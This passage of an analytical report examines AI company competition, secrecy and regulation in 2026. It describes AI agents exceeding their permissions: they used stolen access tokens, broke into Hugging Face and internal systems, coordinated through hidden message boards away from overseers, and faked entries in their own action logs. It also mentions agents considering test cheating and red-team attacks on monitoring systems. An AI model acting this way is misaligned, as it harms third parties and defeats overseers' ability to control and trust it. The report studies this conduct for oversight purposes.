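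The researchers also simulated the game with four simple strategies. Always choosing unsafe development did best when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start unsafely and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start safely and then copy. Two players who use the same copying strategy will take risks in every round or in none, depending on how they began.

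A laboratory game like this can show how people respond when cutting corners is faster and pays better. It can't show that companies face those incentives, because the researchers wrote them into the rules. Evidence about companies has to come from what they have done. The game also doesn't show how much risk competition adds, because every participant had a rival. The fourth premise of the argument depends on a comparison with people who had none. In the game, the danger fell only on the player who caused it, whereas an AI that escaped control could harm everyone.

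### What companies say about their rivals

The most direct evidence comes from decisions that a company says it made because of its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included provisions about rivals in their safety policies, the voluntary documents that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the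 pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. A company statement relayed by Firstpost cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

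- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

This leaves out a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the game theory models. In that case Anthropic gives only a general assurance that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The policy resembles the behaviour of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes full precautions only when its lead is large enough.

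Competition therefore weakened a promise, as Anthropic has said, but there is less evidence that it weakened a safeguard. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. Competition was also only part of the explanation, because Anthropic faced two problems that a developer with no rivals would also have had. First, it said in its announcement of the change that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Second, some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND considers the level of security meant to stop the most capable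 state hackers out of reach at present.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

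The last condition makes a downward spiral less likely than critics might fear. If two companies both followed such a clause, neither could undercut the other, because each would have to stay the more careful of the two. But a third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their safety standards almost to its own level.

The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, OpenAI gains little by having its own model refuse. A misaligned model is a separate danger, because it can escape whether or not a rival's model has. Lowering safeguards against misalignment would therefore almost always increase the overall risk, in which case OpenAI's own conditions should rule it out. The clause permits OpenAI to lower safeguards but isn't evidence that it has done so.

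### Changes with several possible causes

Other changes look like what a race would produce, but nobody has shown that rivals caused them.

Rivalry could affect how much time companies give to testing. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the longest interval between its comprehensive assessments, from three months of accumulated improvements to six, though a large enough increase in the computing power behind a model also triggers an assessment. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, which is a sensible reason unrelated to rivals. OpenAI's framework relies more on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional, slower expert studies to check them. OpenAI attributed the faster releases to technical advances that let it improve models with less training. Rivalry may have encouraged it to use those advances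 quickly, but that is an inference.

Some safety tests are too slow to keep up with AI development, whatever drives its pace. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models really help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic notes that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Monitoring is another example. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company in a race would be reluctant to devote that much computing power to monitoring, but so might a company with no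 rivals that had underestimated the danger.

The most disputed case is the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) withdrew the outlet's earlier story and said the change involved one person, Dylan Scandinaro, who was no longer head of preparedness.

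The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). TNW points out that the newspaper and OpenAI agree on much of the substance. Senior staff in different parts of the company now handle biological risks, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides mainly disagree about whether this still counts as a team. Specialists who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner and have more influence over what gets built, but TNW worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. Scandinaro has moved to work on self-improving AI, so the company did not lose that expertise.

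OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. The company was under commercial pressure. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites Financial Times figures in which Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's rose from $24 billion to about $40 billion in August. But investors would want a company to cut costs before a share sale even if it had no competitors, and nobody has produced a document or witness showing that Anthropic's growth led OpenAI to rearrange its safety staff.

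OpenAI's earlier record makes the suspicion more reasonable. In 2023 it created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI smarter than people, and promised the team's work 20 per cent of its computing power over four years. Bilge (2026), who writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, says in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI disbanded the team within a year and did not keep the promise. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment and now works at Anthropic, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that another team was disbanded in early 2026, though its seven members promoted the company's mission rather than testing models. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports several departures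 from the safety and alignment teams, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

Together, these events suggest that safety teams at OpenAI have had trouble keeping staff and resources. They don't show how much of the trouble came from pressure from rivals and how much from the desire for profit, internal disagreements or ordinary reshuffling.

### What employees say

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026)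 reported that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They wanted the means to do so later, with a neutral party checking that everyone complied.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to a count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that unchecked competition favours those who go fastest and take the greatest risks.

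These people are well placed to know what pressure they work under. But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it was not a revolt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI also helped shape the wording. A company's leaders may find it convenient to blame rivals for risks they themselves chose to take. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies believe competition stops them from slowing down, but it does not identify any skipped test or removed safeguard.

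Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on the early stage of training, which uses the most computation. Coxon left Anthropic and, according to an opinion piece in Financial Express, gave up shares that had not yet vested. Coxon warned that the leading companies are racing towards self-improving superintelligence without having worked out how to keep it under human control, and said that people who work on the technology see a possibility of catastrophic harm within this decade. Giving up money is a stronger sign of sincerity than an executive's signature on a statement the company supports. But Coxon's warning concerns the direction of the whole industry and does not show how a company without rivals would have behaved.

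### Reasons for care despite competition

Thezvi doubts that companies neglect safety because doing so is profitable, and argues that they are "massively underinvesting" in alignment even judged by their own interests, since more trustworthy AI would spread faster and sell better. If that is right, part of the neglect is a mistake, and a company could correct it without waiting for its rivals.

The commercial argument is strongest where customers can see the problem. A customer who finds that a paid coding agent faked its test results has a reason to try another company's agent. But customers can't easily see how well a developer isolates its test machines. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running a prototype that no customer had used. The market rewards everyday reliability much more than the precautions that would matter most in a loss of control.

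Liability has a similar limit. A developer whose AI breaks into another company risks lawsuits and criminal investigations, and Hugging Face had reported the July attack to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. These risks give companies a reason to prevent harm that a court could remedy. But no company can pay more than it is worth. A recent share buyback valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to ETV Bharat. If its AI did $10 trillion of damage, other people would bear more than 90 per cent of the loss even if OpenAI gave up everything it had. If humans permanently lost control of AI, there might no longer be courts to hear their claims.

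OpenAI's pause in some of its training is the best evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its forthcoming model Astra. Eleven days later, it announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold. It said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did reach the Critical level.

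More delays followed in the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

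OpenAI took these steps while Anthropic was bringing in more revenue, so restraint was possible under competitive pressure. But the training pauses lasted only days or weeks, and they came after OpenAI's models had broken out. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back once the danger looks large. A company that waits for an incident before slowing down is relying on being able to survive the first serious one.

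It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level. Some work on Astra continued under the new security requirements, and OpenAI itself decides whether those requirements are strict enough. Meanwhile, it began to rewrite the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rewriting a rule just as it starts to apply invites suspicion, but OpenAI had announced in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable, and someone had to write the missing standards.

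Some of the year's delays were involuntary. Nolan reports that US officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

Companies have also copied one another's precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Anthropic says that some companies later added filters like its own against biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. More recently, OpenAI has called for international standards that would help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Companies also made joint promises in the voluntary White House accord of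 September 2026.

Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment behaved similarly, since a safe choice by one player made a safe choice by the other more likely. However, companies have copied each other most where doing so cost little. Anthropic introduced its current safeguards at what it considers a reasonable cost, and it gave up its promise to pause when it expected the next ones to cost far more. Agreements on expensive measures also raise a legal problem, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

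### Is the race partly a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the AI race is partly a fiction, and that talking about it helps to create the behaviour it describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written mainly about the supposed race between the United States and China, but the reasoning applies to companies too. If a company's leaders expect a rival to rush, they have a reason to rush first. The rival sees this and concludes that the race is real. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave among earlier warnings that such rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible development.

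In a game like the Stag Hunt, players can stop cooperating just because they believe that others will stop. Anthropic's change of policy is close to a real example. The company withdrew its promise because of a situation it expected but had not yet seen. Its rivals now know that Anthropic has made no firm promise to wait if one of them is careless, which gives them less reason to wait themselves.

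AI companies do compete, and billions of dollars in revenue depend on which one has the better model. But the revenue figures are poor evidence of a strict race, in which a small lead decides the outcome. OpenAI started 2026 with more than twice Anthropic's revenue and had lost its lead by the summer, so being ahead did not stop its customers from going elsewhere. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rivals usually take more care when a small lead matters less to the outcome.

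Many in the industry would answer that the main reward is still to come and will go to whichever company first automates AI research. They may be right, but no company has yet won such a reward, so they can only guess at its size. Companies must also guess, in part, how careful their rivals will be while pursuing it, because they can't see most of their rivals' work.

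## What does secrecy between developers and the public change?

People outside the industry see even less of a developer's work than its rivals do. The argument's fifth premise is that this secrecy hides danger from people who might act on it. To support this premise, evidence must show both that companies keep secrets and that someone outside the industry lacked information they could have done something useful with.

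A developer can hide how capable its models are, how they misbehave, and which safeguards it uses. Krishnan reports that Chris Painter of METR asked for more public information on all three at September's Senate hearing.

| Hidden information | Who lacks it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the models are | Governments, forecasters, rivals | Prepare defences and rules in time; rivals might race harder |
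| How the models misbehave | Possible victims, other developers, researchers | Look for the same behaviour and close the same gaps |
| Which safeguards the developer uses | Regulators, researchers, customers | Find weaknesses; attackers could do the same |

### Capabilities, misbehaviour and safeguards

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It expressed more doubt in a private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement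 was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out doubt that would have mattered to a government deciding how soon to act. Rivals would also have wanted to know about this doubt, and whether it would have made them more or less careful depends on how decisive the race is.

Hidden misbehaviour matters most to the people it might harm. On 13 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent in training used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to search for a file, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens and used one to set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's site. If Hugging Face had known, it could have cancelled those tokens, searched for others and watched for similar activity. This might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI found no evidence linking the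 May relay to it, and the agents that carried it out had themselves found 14 credentials in a public dataset. If other developers had known, they could have checked whether their agents were leaving each other messages. Wijk and colleagues mention that people have since reported improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

Outsiders who know how a safeguard works can look for holes in it. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished a three-week attack on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

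Developers also have a reason to keep safeguards secret, since AI agents can read anything published about them. The public paper on ExploitGym led the agents that attacked Hugging Face to believe, wrongly, that the test had a strict scorer. Secrecy about how OpenAI really scored the test protected it, because agents that knew the method could have passed by cheating within hours. But the secrecy also contributed to the attack, because agents that could pass that way would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

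### Models that only the company uses

The risks of AI are harder for outsiders to see when developers use their systems internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research argued that developers will use the most advanced AI systems inside their own companies first, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. It was particularly concerned that a misaligned system might help build its successors, and that a company might gain enormous power without outsiders noticing.

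The July attack is an example of the gap. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the attack began, but only about 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on that model. The rest ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The prototype was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. An evaluation that a company arranges before a release would not cover a prototype like this.

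A model's public behaviour can also be a poor guide to how it behaves inside the company. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that accompany the public version of ChatGPT could make such compromises more than 100 times rarer. The agents in July ran without these additions, so someone who had tested only the public product could have found it well behaved.

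Knowing about unreleased models can change one's view of the whole industry. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Thezvi points out that, based on the company's public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. Until November, a careful outsider could therefore reasonably have doubted an acceleration that Anthropic's staff could see in their own data.

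Outsiders are sometimes given access. METR surveyed four companies' internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and concluded that agents at those companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recounts. The warning came out in May, the same month OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages. This case is awkward for the fifth premise because the public had a relevant warning and the attack happened anyway. However, the warning was too general for Hugging Face to learn from it what OpenAI's agents were doing with its users' tokens.

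### How the July attack became public

The known scale of the attack kept growing for weeks after OpenAI first admitted responsibility.

| Date in 2026 | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 29 July | Hugging Face published a technical account, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's agent had also compromised a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
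| 5 August | OpenAI described the agents' message board at a security conference and said that the activity had begun in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs, which counted about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack |
| By 10 September | Reuters reported that the agents had also communicated through a German-language wiki and more than 10 other websites |

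Branch's main complaint in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) was that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose an incident and what outside researchers and officials learn about it. The article, dated 30 July, referred to "the agent" that had escaped. Four weeks later, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that the attack had involved hundreds of agents instead of one or two.

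Much of the delay has an innocent explanation. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way in August, and Wijk and colleagues saw the company's understanding change alongside theirs. But some of OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier:

- In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were using the board during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
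- On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and took it offline.
- On 6 July OpenAI privately told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know at that point about the message board or its significance. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called the decision to continue testing "reckless". The METR and Redwood investigation can't settle who knew what, because it did not cover when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

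On this evidence, poor communication inside OpenAI did more damage than secrecy towards the public. A duty to tell someone outside the company might still have helped. An official who learned on 5 July that AI agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research system could have asked why the company meant to resume testing two days later. But agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, so a rule that gave companies a month to report would have made no difference to the attack.

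### What METR saw and what the companies removed

In 2026, METR had unusually close access to OpenAI after the July attack and to Anthropic for the study that estimated how much faster its models are improving. Both companies had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports, but METR could tell readers whether the removals mattered to its conclusions.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, November |
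|---|---|---|
| Length of access | Six days on site | About 11 weeks |
| What METR saw | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, over 70,000 of their messages and files, and nine OpenAI researchers | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models, a private version of the risk report, and staff |
| What the company removed | Word-for-word excerpts of reasoning beyond a limit of 30, details of how it trained the prototype, and some figures | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
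| Reason given | Intellectual property | It could speed up other developers |

OpenAI's removals did fairly little harm to the findings. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning they could not quote, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they marked in the text. Anthropic's removals did more harm. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the removed material was hard to describe without giving it away, so readers have to take much of the case for the conclusions on trust.

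The scope of the OpenAI investigation was a more serious limit than the removals. OpenAI chose the dates it would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. OpenAI requested one of them: whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also could not run the prototype, though this may have been a sensible precaution, since OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the model too. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

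The amount of material also affected what the investigators found. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and had given them about 285 records by the end of it. On their second visit, they could identify the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the attack, so most of the relevant agents had to be missing from the records. OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 records, some of which they already had. They discovered only then that agents had successfully faked entries in the records of their own actions. They would have missed this if OpenAI had held them to the original two days. A short audit based on files chosen by the company could miss something just as important without anyone realising.

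### The case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the November removals in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of Anthropic's speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

Safety is a good reason to keep research methods secret. If one company finds a way to double the pace of its research and its rivals copy it, they all reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less time to prepare. In Gan's model, sharing slows companies down only if they share everything at once, and none of them has offered to do that. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had commercial reasons to make the removals it justified on safety grounds. Outsiders can't tell how much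 each motive counted. The safety argument is also much weaker for results than for methods. A rival that learns Anthropic's progress has doubled may hurry, but it won't learn how to do the same.

Secrecy can also keep useful information from attackers. OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to imitate the way its agents worked together, and a description of an unrepaired flaw would help them immediately. Its private warning to JFrog followed the usual practice in computer security, which is to tell the maker about a flaw first and publish later. By 26 August OpenAI had worked with JFrog to test repairs, and its report described several of the flaws in detail. This kind of secrecy can end once the flaws are repaired, and it doesn't require a company to hide that something went wrong.

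Companies might also respond to disclosure rules by not looking for problems. METR conceded this in a June 2025 note, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. A developer that never reads its agents' reasoning will have little misbehaviour to report. A more open developer may look worse than it is, as Anthropic may in METR's list of incidents. Rules could reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents as well as report what they find.

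### Telling an auditor without telling rivals

Most of these arguments are against telling the public, and they are much weaker against telling a regulator or an auditor who can keep a secret. METR's 2025 note proposed disclosure in tiers, in which a company might share its more sensitive information only with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR (2025) commented publicly on what Anthropic had taken out. Under a similar arrangement in 2026, METR saw that Anthropic's public statement about its research speed was more confident than its private one. METR could tell readers about the difference without revealing Anthropic's methods to rivals. But it published this in November, about three months after Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had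 trained more models by then. McCandlish says Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, which could shorten the delay.

An auditor that works with several rivals is an attractive target for spies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

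An auditor's independence may be harder to protect than a developer's secrets. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though it accepts free use of their models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in their six days at OpenAI. METR also needs companies to keep inviting it. The three investigators admit they worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their report is unflattering to OpenAI. Still, an auditor that companies could not turn away would face less of this pressure.

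Whistleblower protection applies when an employee knows about a danger that the company wants to keep quiet. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, argued that ordinary protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated. A confidential channel to a regulator would let employees raise such concerns without publishing anything a rival could use.

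It might not have prevented the July attack. The staff who dealt with the June alert saw what the agents were doing but didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test, so they had no reason to go over their managers' heads. Wijk and colleagues found that none of the agents told a human either, though between three and six briefly considered it. An outside inspector with regular access might have judged the June alert differently, but METR got access only after the attack and had no authority to halt a test.

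## What do current rules require, and would stronger ones prevent the outcome?

When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, no American AI law gave any official the power to stop them, and that was still true in December. Most existing rules take effect when a company releases a model, but the July attack came mainly from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### The White House accord

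The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed it alongside executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
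2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord covers more of AI development than most laws do, because its first layer applies to training. But it sets no penalties and, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promise might face a lawsuit for misleading investors, but no official could use the accord to halt a training run.

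The auditor also only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and a weak control can meet that test. If a company chose to monitor one agent in a thousand, the auditor could confirm this without asking whether it was enough. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard, so each company can choose its own.

On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The companies write these standards themselves, so they could meet every deadline with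 weak ones.

### What Congress has considered

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its terms. A safety board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

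Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that independent judges should have a role, and that any federal standard must also address the differing state laws. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure is little evidence of how many senators supported it. Warner has promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

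Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul, another Republican, had used the same power against a Republican bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Cruz has been negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By late September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

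The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would go furthest towards stopping a model before release. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, written by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

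This power might not have stopped the July attack. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In early July OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over an internal system and that some had reached the internet without permission. An official would have struggled to argue from this that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill's reporting duty might have helped more, because a loss of control is reportable without proof of harm on that scale. The bill would also have required the largest developers to give licensed outside assessors access to unredacted records at any time. An assessor who looked at the right records could have warned OpenAI before it resumed testing.

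The bill's prospects have improved but are uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They still lack the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate and the 67 needed to override a presidential veto. Trahan is rewriting the bill to add audits of AI that helps build new models, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Other members want to go further. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

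### California, New York and the attempt to override them

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires some developers to publish a framework for managing risks and to report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework, and they must also follow it. If they don't, they face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law therefore makes a company's voluntary policy legally binding, but the company still decides most of what the policy contains and may weaken it later.

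SB 53 covers internal use, though lightly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Before passing the bill, legislators moved these assessments out of public view and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to another California Legislature analysis. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified in that category. It might have qualified in the category for models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the risk of catastrophe.

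New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law does not require outside audits but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A deadline that short could matter in an attack that lasts several days. Neither New York's law nor California's gives an official the power to halt training.

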